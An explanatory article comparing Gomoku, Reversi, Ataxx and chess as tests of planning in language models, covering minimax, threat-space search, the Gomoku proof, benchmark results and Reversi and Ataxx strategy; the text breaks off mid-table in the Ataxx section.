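# Perfect-information games as tests of planning in language models: Gomoku, Reversi, Ataxx and chess compared

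## What can a game without luck or hidden information show about planning?

Gomoku, Reversi, Ataxx and chess are two-player board games with no luck or hidden information. In Gomoku, players race to line up five stones on a 15×15 grid. In Reversi, played on an 8×8 board, a new disc flips any enemy discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. In Ataxx, a piece either copies itself to a neighbouring square or jumps two squares away, then converts the enemy pieces next to where it lands. Researchers use these games to test whether large language models, programs such as GPT, Gemini and Claude that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, can plan, that is, choose a move now because of where it leads several moves later.

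All four games are deterministic, meaning a move in a given position always has the same effect. They have perfect information, since every player sees the whole state of the game at every turn. They are also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Poker and mahjong are neither deterministic nor perfect-information games, because the cards or tiles are shuffled and players cannot see each other's hands.

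Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) took from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games the result that every chess position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This class is the position's game-theoretic value. Shannon pointed out that two perfect players could settle the game from the starting position without making a move. A player who loses from a drawn or won position must have made at least one move that gave up some of the position's value, and cannot attribute the loss to luck.

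Removing luck can also reduce the number of games needed to compare players. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sets language models against ranked game programs, scheduled 32 games per match-up in the board games but 64 in the card and tile games, where luck makes results less reliable. Some chance remains even in chess, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and so may play different moves in the same position.

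Shannon had picked chess for a machine because its rules and goal are sharply defined, because it is neither trivial nor hopeless, and because people generally think that playing it well takes thought. Alan Turing wrote about chess programs in the same period. For decades researchers then tracked the progress of AI by matching programs against stronger and stronger humans, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. After that, as Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, recount, specialised programs were superhuman and chess became less common as a yardstick. Language models brought it back, because nobody had built them to play games and they played badly. When Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where models play one another, in August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gave the reasons. With fixed question sets it is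 hard to know whether a model is solving a problem or remembering an answer, and scores close to 100% no longer separate one model from another. A game has a clear winner and gets harder as the opponent improves. (The point about memory is weaker for chess than it sounds, given how many openings and annotated games are on the web.)

### Trees and minimax

Game programmers count in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so what chess players call a move is two plies. A game tree starts at any position and has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every legal reply, and so on until each line of play ends. The branching factor is the typical number of branches at each position.

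Shannon estimated the branching factor of chess at about 30, from counts in master games. A tree with branching factor *b* has roughly *b* to the power *d* end points after *d* plies, so two plies of chess give about 900 and six give more than 700 million. Shannon estimated that complete games have 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined a million of these per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

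The number of possible positions in a game is, on its own, a poor guide to the game's difficulty. Li and colleagues list about 10²³ positions for Ataxx, 10³⁰ for Reversi, 10⁴³ for chess and 10¹⁰⁷ for Gomoku, yet Gomoku without opening restrictions is solved, and researchers have known a winning strategy since the 1990s.

To choose a move from a game tree, a player has to work backwards from the ends of its branches. The standard rule is minimax, which picks the move that leaves the player best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and each number is the value of the resulting position for White.

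| White's move | After Black's two replies | Best case for White | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −2 | +3 | −2 |
| B | +1 or 0 | +1 | 0 |

Move A can lead to the best outcome in the tree, so a player who looks only for that outcome will choose it. But Black chooses the reply, and will choose the one that gives −2. After B, White's worst outcome is 0, so minimax picks B. White chooses the move *i* that maximises the minimum of *f*(*i*, *j*) over Black's replies *j*. In a deeper tree, maximising and minimising alternate with each ply.

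If Black replied at random in this example, A and B would both be worth +0.5 on average, and White would have no reason to prefer either. So a player who never considers replies can look competent against a random mover, the weakest opponent in BotzoneBench, and then lose badly to one that exploits mistakes.

### Three ways to arrive at a good move

Minimax needs a value for each position where the search tree ends. If the tree runs to the end of the game, the rules supply that value as a win, draw or loss. If it stops earlier, the value has to come from positional evaluation, which estimates who stands better from the features of the position, without playing it out. Shannon's rough version for chess counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.

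Search means playing moves out in the head or in a machine. Its depth is the number of plies it looks ahead, and its breadth is the number of candidate first moves it considers. Humans search narrowly. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cites, a chess master thinking aloud went through 16 lines of play, the longest nine plies, and considered 44 positions in all. A machine that tried every line to a depth of six plies would have had to evaluate about a billion positions.

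The master needs only 44 because of pattern recognition. Shannon credited masters with knowing hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, such as the knight sacrifice on the square f7, which they use to direct their calculations towards the lines most likely to work. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon later made pattern recognition central to their account of chess skill. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) summarises their finding that experts quickly recognise meaningful configurations, and that this shapes which moves they analyse.

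These abilities can stand in for one another, and Nim is an extreme case. Players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game has an exact evaluation. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3, for example, give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A player who knows this rule needs no search beyond listing the available moves and looking for one that leaves an even number of ones in every column.

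A player who can search every line to the end of the game only needs to recognize who has won, and never has to evaluate an unfinished position. Shannon considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position. A player with this dictionary would need neither evaluation nor search, but chess has far too many positions for anyone to compile one.

Real players fall between these extremes and combine the methods, partly because each compensates for the others' weaknesses. For example, counting pieces is misleading in the middle of a queen exchange, when White has just captured a queen and seems to be 9 points ahead, but Black recaptures one ply later. Shannon's solution was to keep searching until the position is quiet and evaluate it only then.

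Researchers can measure how much search adds to a chess network's strength by testing the network with and without it. Given a position, a modern network ranks the legal moves, which is close to pattern recognition, and estimates the result. A search routine can use both outputs, or the network can simply play its top-ranked move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports ratings for the same network in both modes. Without search, it rated 1,658 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side scores about ten times as much as its opponent. With 100,000 searches per move, it rated 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search contributed only 137 points of that gain.

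More training can replace search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that, with each tenfold increase in training computation, programs on a 9×9 board could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during games, down to a search of a single position. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes the chess network Leela as playing at a near-superhuman level without a search routine. This leaves open whether the network does something like looking ahead within its layers.

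### How a language model takes its turn

A conventional game program (an engine) stores the board as data and cannot lose track of it. A language model receives and returns text, so researchers need software, which Google calls a harness, to connect the model to the game.

In Li and colleagues' version, the model first receives a fixed prompt with the rules, the notation and the required answer format. Each turn, it receives a new message with the current position. For Ataxx, this is a 7×7 grid of characters, with "@" for the model's own pieces, "*" for the opponent's and a dot for an empty square, followed by a list of every legal move. The model writes a short evaluation of a few promising moves, a reason for its choice, and the move. The harness extracts the move, plays it and passes the new position to the opponent. If the model doesn't answer within 300 seconds, it triggers an error.

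Other harnesses follow much the same cycle. *Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) prompts the model to give its reasoning before its move, so that it does not choose first and justify the choice afterwards, and records illegal moves as well as results. Chess studies often use FEN, a standard notation that writes a position as one line of letters and digits. Wen and colleagues prefer such notations because models have almost certainly seen them in training and do not need an invented format explained to them.

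Small choices in the harness change what a game tests. Giving the model a list of legal moves means it has less work to do in reading the board. Li and colleagues meant to leave strategy entirely to the models, but their Gomoku prompt tells the model to look for clusters of stones, check for the opponent's threats and then look for its own winning moves. Those steps roughly summarize how to play Gomoku, so results under that prompt probably overstate the planning ability of a model that would not have checked for threats on its own.

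Unlike a game-playing engine, a language model has no built-in search routine. If it searches, it does so either in the computation behind each word or in its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Researchers can read the trace, but it may not be an accurate record of the search. A model may also misread the grid and write a sensible analysis of a position that is not on the board.

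### Ratings, and what they leave out

The usual summary of many games is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Players gain points when they do better than their rating predicted and lose points when they do worse. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

Here E is the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. E is 0.5 for equal ratings, 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.91 for a 400-point lead. In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues rated QUEEN, a small language model they had joined to the Leela network, at 2697 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201. The formula gives 0.946 for this 496-point gap, which they report as a win rate of 94.6%, though strictly it is an expected score.

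Ratings measure only differences between players, so they can be compared only within the same pool of opponents. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also includes a smaller network rated 2,697 at 10,000 searches per move. This is exactly QUEEN's rating, but the match is a coincidence because only QUEEN's rating is tied to the online chess site Lichess.

Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each model just 32 games. Even between equal players who never draw, that leaves a margin of error of roughly 120 points either way. The 130 points between Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol (2071) in their results could well be noise.

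Ratings can hide large differences between the weakest models. C1-4B, a small model with special training in chess, lost all 32 of its games and received a rating of 514. No finite rating fits a score of zero, so 514 looks like a floor rather than a measurement. Two stripped-down versions of QUEEN are also rated 514. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, however, C1-4B's first move avoided a serious mistake 43.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% and 1.3% for the two versions of QUEEN.

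Strong results are also hard to interpret. In the small tree above, one player might choose B because it remembers the position, another because the board after B looks better at a glance, and a third because it worked through all four replies. An observer sees the same move each time, and if the three keep agreeing, they will also have the same win rate. Ciancarini and Pareschi stress this point, citing an experiment by Anian Ruoss and colleagues in which a network trained on positions labelled with engine evaluations reached grandmaster level without explicit search. They add that a model that loses whole games may still judge single positions well.

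A leaderboard cannot show how a model chose its moves. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, wrote for Google DeepMind in February that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" where engines calculate, and pointed to the models' written thoughts about pawn structure and king safety. Kelly may be right, but a model can use the vocabulary of chess strategy however it produced the move. Evidence about the process has to come from testing models on unfamiliar positions where memory is little help, restricting how much a system can compute, or inspecting the network itself. Such work is still fairly rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, covering humans as well as machines. Of these, 63 examined the choice of a move, 17 examined planning, and five tested whether the stated reasoning matched the process behind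 the decision.

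## What does Gomoku test?

Gomoku has the simplest rules of the four games. Black and White take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a 15×15 board, with Black moving first. The first player to get five stones in an unbroken line (across, down or diagonally) wins. Stones never move or get captured. If the board fills up with no line of five, the game is a draw. Columns run from A to O and rows from 1 to 15, so the centre of the board is H8.

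Moving first is a large advantage in Gomoku, and most variants of the game are designed to reduce it. Free-style Gomoku counts a line of six or more stones (an overline) as a win, while standard Gomoku counts only exactly five. In professional Gomoku, Black must start in the centre, White must reply next to that stone, and Black's second stone must be outside the 5×5 block around the centre. Renju, a variant with professional players in Japan, forbids only Black from making overlines and certain double threats. In its professional version, one player also chooses colours after the opening. The language-model competitions discussed below have no such opening rules, so the first player keeps the whole advantage.

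### Threats

*Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search* (Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens) defines the game's main threats by the stones in a line and the empty cells around them. A four is a line of five cells in which one player holds four and the fifth is empty. The opponent has to fill that cell immediately. If the four stones are adjacent and the cells at both ends are empty, the player has an open four, and the game is effectively over because the opponent can fill only one end.

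An open three is a row of three stones that can become an open four on the next move. This requires an empty cell on each side of the row and at least one more empty cell beyond those. The opponent also has to respond to an open three immediately, even though five in a row is still two moves away. A double threat is a pair of threats that no single reply can stop, such as two open threes, two fours, or one of each.

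Suppose Black has stones on F8, G8, H9 and H10, the nearby cells are empty, and White has no threats. It is Black's turn.

| Ply | Move | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black H8 | Makes two open threes, F8–H8 in the row and H8–H10 in the column |
| 2 | White I8 | Stops the row |
| 3 | Black H11 | Makes an open four, H8–H11 |
| 4 | White H12 | Blocks one end |
| 5 | Black H7 | Completes five, H7–H11 |

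White's choice at ply 2 makes no difference. A stone on E8 or I8 stops the row and a stone on H7 or H11 stops the column, but no cell does both. If White stops the column, Black extends the row instead. It does matter that White has no threats: with an open three of its own, White would answer H8 by making an open four, and would win first. (Under renju rules Black could not play H8 at all, because a double three is one of the forbidden patterns.)

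A player who knows the double-three pattern sees that the two pairs of stones meet at H8 and plays there without calculating, while one who doesn't has to follow the line to the fifth ply to find out that H8 wins. If White also has four stones on the board, 217 cells are empty and there are about 460 billion ways to play the next five plies, but almost all of them are irrelevant. If Black considers only the White replies that block something, there are four at ply 2 and two at ply 4. With one good Black move after each, that leaves eight lines.

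### Searching only the threats

At two Computer Olympiads (tournaments for game programs), Allis and colleagues watched two strong Russian players, both 5th dan, analyse positions. The players quickly found winning attacks, typically 5 to 20 plies long. They picked a part of the board where the attacker's stones seemed to work well together, went through the attacker's threats while mostly ignoring the defender's replies, and checked the defence only once they had a promising attack. Programs of the time relied more on brute force. Vertex, the 1991 world champion program, considered the 14 most promising moves in each position and searched to a standard depth of 16 plies.

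Threat-space search turns the experts' method into a procedure:

1. List the attacker's moves that make a four or a three, and ignore all other moves.
2. Play one of them, and give the defender every direct answer at the same time. A four has one answer and a three has two or three, so the defender may get up to three stones for the attacker's one.
3. Continue only with threats that use the stone just played. If the search runs out of these, look for separate threats whose new stones lie close together on one line, and try to build on them jointly.
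4. When a line reaches an open four or a five, check it for counterattacks. Keep the attacker's moves fixed and look for fours that the defender could play in between, either to win or to occupy a cell that the attack needs.

The second step keeps the tree narrow. In free-style Gomoku an extra stone never hurts its owner, so an attack that works against all the answers together also works against each one separately. The program therefore doesn't have to branch on the defender's choice, which makes this a single-player search. In the example above, Black plays H8 and White gets both E8 and I8. Black then plays H11 and has an open four, so the program finds the win after two attacking moves.

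The third step removes threats that don't contribute to a win. Allis and colleagues give a position in which Black can make fours at 16 places around the board. Black can play these out in about 10 million ways, and a human sees at once that none of them wins. They then change the position slightly to give Black a winning attack. The threat-space search tree for the new position has 24 entries, including two ways to win.

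Threat-space search misses some wins because giving the defender three stones at once may allow a counterattack that no single stone would have allowed. It failed to find a win in three of 12 test positions. In the other nine, it examined between 83 and 677 positions, while the basic version of an older program, Polygon, examined between 3 and 87 times as many.

### Proving that Black wins

Japanese professionals had said for decades that the first player wins, but their published analyses left out most of White's replies. After a first stone in the centre, White has 35 distinct moves, and the standard book covered only the two next to that stone. Threat-space search could not analyse the remaining replies on its own, because an almost empty board has no threats to search. Allis and colleagues therefore combined it with proof-number search in a program called Victoria.

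To prove that Black wins a position, a program needs one winning move if it is Black's turn, but an answer to every legal move if it is White's. The proof number of a position is the smallest number of undecided positions that would have to turn out as Black wins to complete the proof. It is at least 200 if White has 200 undecided replies, but can be as low as 1 if White must block a four. The disproof number is the smallest number of undecided positions that would have to turn out otherwise to show that Black cannot win. The program uses both numbers to choose which position to expand next, so it tends to search lines in which White has few options.

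At each new position, Victoria first ran a threat-space search, which took about a tenth of a second on average. If the search found a winning attack for the player to move, Victoria counted the position as a win for that player. If not, proof-number search added the possible next moves to the tree.

Victoria searched only the ten most promising moves for Black, which is safe because a proof needs just one winning move. But it had to account for every White reply, and there were usually more than 200. To narrow these down, the program first tested what happened if White passed. If Black then had a winning attack, White's real move had to interfere with it. Usually only 10 to 50 moves could do so, and the rest lost to the attack already found.

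*Go-Moku*, a chapter of Allis's doctoral thesis, reports how much computation the proofs took. Free-style Gomoku took 11.9 days of processor time and standard Gomoku took 15.1. The work was spread over about ten workstations that were free only outside office hours. The search trees contained 5.3 million and 6.3 million positions respectively, of which the finished proofs needed 138,790 and 153,284. The deepest positions in both proofs are 35 plies from the start, and Black may need a few more moves to win from there. Two of the longest games run to plies 39 and 45.

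Allis manually split the game into several hundred subproblems and chose several hundred of Black's moves, mostly with the help of the Japanese book. This does not weaken the proof, because the program still had to show that those moves win. To catch bugs, a separate program checked that the finished database had an answer for Black to every White move. It found missing data and one programming error before the final versions passed. However, it used the same threat-search code as Victoria, so it could have missed an error there.

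Because of the proof, it matters which colour the model plays in a test. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025), the model always plays Black and moves first, so every game it loses is one it could have won with perfect play. The proof doesn't cover the balanced openings that serious players use. *Rapfi* (2025), which describes a modern Gomoku engine, notes that many programs still fall short of perfect play from these openings.

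### Patterns or depth?

Much of the skill in an ordinary game lies in noticing a few stones in a line and blocking them in time, although Victoria needed a huge search tree to prove the result. Looking far ahead helps mainly in forced sequences, where each threat leaves the opponent one to three sensible replies. When neither player had a winning attack, the experts Allis and colleagues observed relied largely on "good shape", meaning arrangements of stones they knew to work well together.

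*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that patterns are important. In it, language models wrote parts of game-playing programs, including rules for Gomoku that detect threats along open lines. A program using these rules won every game against a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), both without search and when both sides could search, at all five search budgets tested. The network also scored 0% against a conventional Gomoku engine, with or without search. Search at these budgets evidently did not make up for missing the patterns.

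*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark for groups of cooperating models, goes further and grades single Gomoku moves with no look-ahead. A move earns points for the pattern it makes and for the pattern it denies the opponent. An open three is worth 3 points, an open four 4 and a five 5, and a move that makes two patterns earns points for both. In the worked example, H8 would earn 6 points for its two open threes and a move that makes only one would earn 3, so the winning move scores higher even though the win is five plies away.

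Across 11 ways of organising the same language model, the average grade correlated strongly with the win rate (0.945). This is partly because a player has to make a five to win, and making a five earns points. A player who looked further ahead would probably also make more fours and open threes. So the correlation supports the grade as a measure of good Gomoku moves, but it doesn't show that look-ahead is useless.

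### Language models at the board

Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, had seven models and a random mover play one another at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku. The models are more than two years old, so the results are now history. Each model met every opponent five times as first player and five times as second. The prompt asked for the coordinates of a move and no commentary, which left the models no room to work through a line in writing. These are the win rates in Gomoku for six of the models when the prompt listed the stones by row and column:

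| Model | Won as first player | Won as second player |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 46% |
| Llama3-70B | 66% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 37% |

The random mover never won, and including it inflates the models' results in the second column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 9 of its 35 games as second player, but 5 of those wins were against the random mover, so it won only 4 of 30 games against other models.

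The gap between the columns probably reflects poor blocking rather than the theoretical first-player win. If neither side blocks reliably, the game is a race to five stones, and the first player starts one stone ahead. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash overlooked even their own winning moves, which required looking only one ply ahead. Each had four stones in a line with the fifth cell free and played elsewhere about 1.87 times per game. A model that overlooked the same cell for several turns presumably added to the count each time.

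It is unclear whether the models were worse at winning or at blocking. Topsakal and colleagues report more missed wins than missed blocks per game, but more missed blocks than missed wins per valid move. Dividing both counts by the same number of moves could not reverse their order, so one of the two sets of figures may be wrong.

Missed blocks still decided games a year later. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran three round-robin tournaments among 20 models under the exactly-five rule. Games lasted about 27 plies on average, and the shortest lasted nine. The nine-ply wins are better evidence of weak opposition than of the "highly proficient" strategies that Zhou and colleagues attribute to some models. Black can win on the ninth ply only by placing all five stones in the same line, and White can prevent this by using the turns after Black's third and fourth stones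 to block.

DeepSeek-V3 came first with a rating of 1670, winning 17 of 19 games in an average tournament. DeepSeek-R1 won nine, and o4-mini came last with a rating of 1306 and one win. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but that evidently did not guarantee good Gomoku play. The ranking is rough. The results contained 93 cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the largest included 17 of the 20 players. Each pair also met only three times, so small differences in rating mean little.

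### Stones on occupied cells

A language model has to make legal moves before Gomoku can test whether it notices threats. This was a serious obstacle for *LLM-Gomoku* (Wang, 2025), a system built around DeepSeek-V2.5, because the model often chose occupied cells. Wang tried asking again until the answer was legal, and listing the illegal cells in the prompt. Both helped early in the game, but they weren't enough as the board filled up, and the program got stuck in endless retries.

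Wang did not test why this happened. The number of errors could grow because the model tracks the board less accurately as more moves are played. A simpler possible explanation is that good Gomoku moves usually lie close to existing stones, so a model that picks the right area without checking whether the exact cell is empty will choose occupied cells more often as that area fills.

Wang solved this by treating the model's answer as a suggestion. The system takes the suggested cell and its immediate neighbours, discards the occupied ones, asks the model to score each of the rest, and plays the highest-scoring cell. If all of them are occupied, it considers cells farther away. Scoring the cells in parallel cut the time per move from 150 seconds to 28.

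To improve play, Wang collected 52 Gomoku strategies and nine types of reasoning, such as cause and effect or comparison. A small neural network takes the board as input and picks one strategy and one type of reasoning to put in the prompt. Wang trained this network, but not the language model, on 1,046 games that the system played against itself, using the language model's estimates of each side's winning chances as the reward.

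Wang measured progress by how long the system survived against AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, averaged over eight games:

| Version | Moves survived | Could finish games reliably |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | 5 | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6 | No |
| Randomly chosen strategy | 7 | No |
| With scoring of nearby cells | 7 | Yes |
| After 100 training games | 9 | Yes |
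| After 500 training games | 11 | Yes |
| After 1,000 training games | 12 | Yes |

A player needs at least five stones to complete a line, so a system that survives only five moves has lost about as quickly as possible. Surviving twelve is clearly better, but that is still a short game, and Wang reports no wins against AlphaZero. Scoring nearby cells made the moves legal but didn't help the system last longer. The later gains came with training the network that picks the strategy, which suggests that the language model could already use some Gomoku advice but was poor at choosing advice that fitted the position.

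### Three players are better than one

The most recent results come from the September 2026 *MASTraceBench* experiments by Li and colleagues, which used Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. For each method of combining several copies of the model, the combined copies played 50 games against a single copy, half of them as Black.

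Three copies of the model that each proposed a move and then voted won 50% of their games, no better than one copy playing alone. When the three saw one another's proposals and could change their minds before voting, they won 80%. With 50 games, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 points, so the improvement over a plain vote is real. Another method won 76%, which is too close to 80% to show which is better. The discussion used 4.6 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as a single copy.

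The grades for individual moves help explain the difference. On a 100-point scale, the move that won a plain vote scored on average 11.9 points less than the best of the three proposals, so a copy with a better move was often outvoted. After discussion, the gap was only 1.3 points. Discussion seldom produced a move better than the best initial proposal in any of the benchmark's six tasks, so it probably helped the copies recognise a good move more than it helped them plan further ahead. Recognising a good move matters a lot in Gomoku, because one overlooked threat can lose the game.

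Testing depth separately would require positions where the winning move creates no obvious pattern and wins only after several forced replies. Threat-space search could confirm many such wins and count the plies. *MME-CC* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, already includes Gomoku endgames with exactly one winning move. It shows them with pieces from other games, such as Chinese chess, to make them less familiar. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) instead uses models' reasoning traces to reconstruct which moves they considered in four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board.

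## What do Reversi and Ataxx test, where a move changes the owner of other pieces?

In Reversi and Ataxx, one move can turn several enemy pieces into the mover's own, whereas a Gomoku stone never changes colour. The player with more pieces at the end wins, and both players can see the current score on the board at any time, but taking as many pieces as possible on every turn tends to lose in both games.

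### Reversi: the rules and the count

Othello is the trade name of the modern version of Reversi. *Othello* (Rose, 2005), a strategy book by the 2001 world champion, sets out the rules. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 at the top to 8 at the bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

In Reversi, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enemy discs enclosed this way change colour, in every direction. A player must pass if they have no legal move and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither side can move.

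In Reversi, a move that flips *f* discs adds *f* + 1 discs to the mover's count and removes *f* from the opponent's, so the difference shifts by 2*f* + 1 in the mover's favor. Every move flips at least one disc, so the shift is at least 3. Black's first move always flips exactly one, which changes the count from 2–2 to 4–1.

The following composed position has three empty squares, and it is White's turn. White has 28 discs and Black has 33.

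```
    a b c d e f g h
1   . W W W W W W W
2   B . W B B W W W
3   B B B B W B W W
4   B W B B B W B W
5   B B W B B B W B
6   B B B W B W B B
7   B B W W W W B B
8   B B W B . W W B
```

White can play b2, which flips four discs (b3, c3, d4 and e5), or e8, which flips only d8. Neither side can play the corner a1 yet, because a disc there would enclose nothing.

| White's first move | What follows | Result |
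|---|---|---|
| b2, gaining 9 | Black a1 gains 11, White e8 gains 3 | Black wins 34–30 |
| e8, gaining 3 | Black b2 gains 3, White a1 gains 9 | White wins 34–30 |

The bigger capture loses because White's disc on b2 lets Black take the a1 corner along the long diagonal. That move takes back three of the four discs White just flipped, along with b2 and f6. If White plays e8 instead, Black's only legal move is b2, and White gets the corner.

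### Corners, mobility and parity

A disc in a corner is stable, meaning that nobody can ever flip it, because no line continues past it. It also protects the discs next to it on the edge, and a player can often build a large stable group outwards from there. The squares next to a corner are dangerous because playing there can let the opponent take the corner. Rose calls the diagonal neighbour (b2, for example) an X-square and warns that playing there early almost always gives the corner away.

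Decent players will not give up a corner voluntarily, so the skill lies in reducing their mobility, the number of legal moves they have, until they have no other choice. In one of Rose's examples, a beginner playing White flips nine discs with g3. White had nine legal moves before g3 but has only two after Black's reply, and both give up a corner. Black's legal moves rise from seven to seventeen.

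Seven of the nine flipped discs were frontier discs, meaning they bordered an empty square. A player can move only by flipping enemy discs, so a player who owns the whole outer wall has none to flip on the far side of it, while the opponent can flip the wall from almost anywhere. Good players therefore prefer quiet moves, which flip a few interior discs and create few new frontier discs.

Rose tested an extreme case of this with the engine WZebra. In a common opening position, WZebra estimated that White would win by about 2 discs. When Rose gave White an extra turn, the estimate changed to a loss by about 9. After several more extra turns for White, Black had only one disc left, but White had no good moves, and the estimate was a loss by about 35.

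A Reversi player can win without leading on discs for most of the game. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (Miller Noever and Noever, 2022) describes a 1977 world championship game that Black won 52–12 after being ahead on discs for only 15 of the game's 60 moves.

Parity matters near the end, when the empty squares have split into separate regions. Making the last move in a region is usually good because the opponent can't reply there. In the position above, e8 is a region of one square, and a1 and b2 form a region of two. White fills the single square, Black has to open the pair, and White closes it. Black moves first and there are 60 squares to fill, so White makes the last move of the game unless a player has to pass. Even so, perfect play ends in a draw, as Rose thought in 2005 and a later proof confirmed.

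### Scoring a position with a table

A program can apply this advice simply by giving each square a fixed weight. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (Jaśkowski, 2014) includes a table of weights that Yoshioka and colleagues set by hand. Researchers have often used a player based on this table as a standard opponent. These are the weights for the top left quarter of the board, and the other three quarters are mirror images.

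| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The score of a position is the sum of *w* × *b* over all squares, where *w* is the weight and *b* is +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. A positive score favours Black. For the position above:

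| Squares | Black has | White has | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 2 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Next to a corner | 6 | 5 | −0.25 |
| All others | 25 | 22 | −0.03 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | +0.72 |

If White plays b2, the score rises to 0.81, and if White plays e8, it falls to 0.57. White wants a low score, so a program that looks one ply ahead with this table picks e8, the winning move. A program that counted discs would have picked b2. The table is worse at judging who is winning, since the score of 0.72 before White's move favours Black, although White wins with correct play.

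One reason is that the table's weights never change. Black owns the corner a8, and White can never flip the black discs on a7, b7 and b8. The table still subtracts 0.75 from Black's score for them, as if the corner were open. It also has no term for mobility, so it cannot represent the main idea in Rose's book. In a 1992 game between two world champions, Hideshi Tamenori deliberately let Ken'ichi Ishii take a corner. Tamenori then filled the square next to it, and Ishii had to move again with fewer safe moves than before. The table would have counted mainly the lost corner.

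The table is also weak because it scores each square separately. To measure how much this hurts play, Jaśkowski trained an evaluation that scores pairs of adjacent squares instead. It has 288 weights, one for each combination of black, white and empty on each distinct pair. Both programs searched only one ply ahead, and a random move replaced the chosen one 10% of the time to vary the games. The pair evaluation scored about 96% against the table. Using rows of three squares gave no improvement, and using rows of four gave worse results. Adjacent squares evidently provide much of the information the table lacks, at least for players that barely search.

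Strong engines combine such patterns with extensive search. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Reversi programmers often use square tables together with mobility and patterns, because the disc count decides the game but swings too much to be a useful guide before the end. *OLIVAW* (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021) reports that engines examine hundreds of millions of positions per move in the middle of the game. Some 20 to 30 moves before the end, they search every remaining line and play perfectly. They can do this because every move fills a square and there are only about ten legal moves at a time.

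Norelli and Panconesi's own program, OLIVAW, needed far less search. It learned from about 50,000 games against itself and reached the level of the best human players, examining around a thousand positions per move in its games against humans. Without search, its neural network played rather weakly. So judging positions well greatly reduces the search that Reversi requires, but doesn't remove the need for it.

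### Ataxx: clones and jumps

Ataxx began as a video game in the late 1980s. Bright (2010), in *CS 686 Programming Project*, describes the usual version, on a 7×7 board. Player X starts with pieces on a1 and g7 and player O with pieces on g1 and a7. On each turn a player does one of two things:

- **Clone:** add a new piece on an empty cell next to one of the player's own, diagonals included.
- **Jump:** move a piece to an empty cell two away, leaving its old cell empty. The jump can be straight, diagonal or shaped like a chess knight's move, and it can pass over other pieces.

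After a move in Ataxx, all enemy pieces next to the destination change owner. A player who cannot move passes. The game ends when the board is full or one side has no pieces left. A full board has 49 pieces, an odd number, so the game cannot end in a tie when the board is full.

A clone that converts *c* pieces changes the difference by 1 + 2*c*, as in Reversi. A jump adds no new piece, so it changes the difference by only 2*c*. If a player can reach the same cell either way, the clone adds one more to the difference and leaves no cell empty. But a jump reaches further, so it can land on a cell that isn't next to any of the player's pieces.

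The score can change very quickly. These are four consecutive plies from a game between Bright's program, playing X, and the program in the 1993 puzzle game *The 7th Guest*. Each player had four pieces before the first ply.

| Move | Pieces converted | Gain for the mover | X's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
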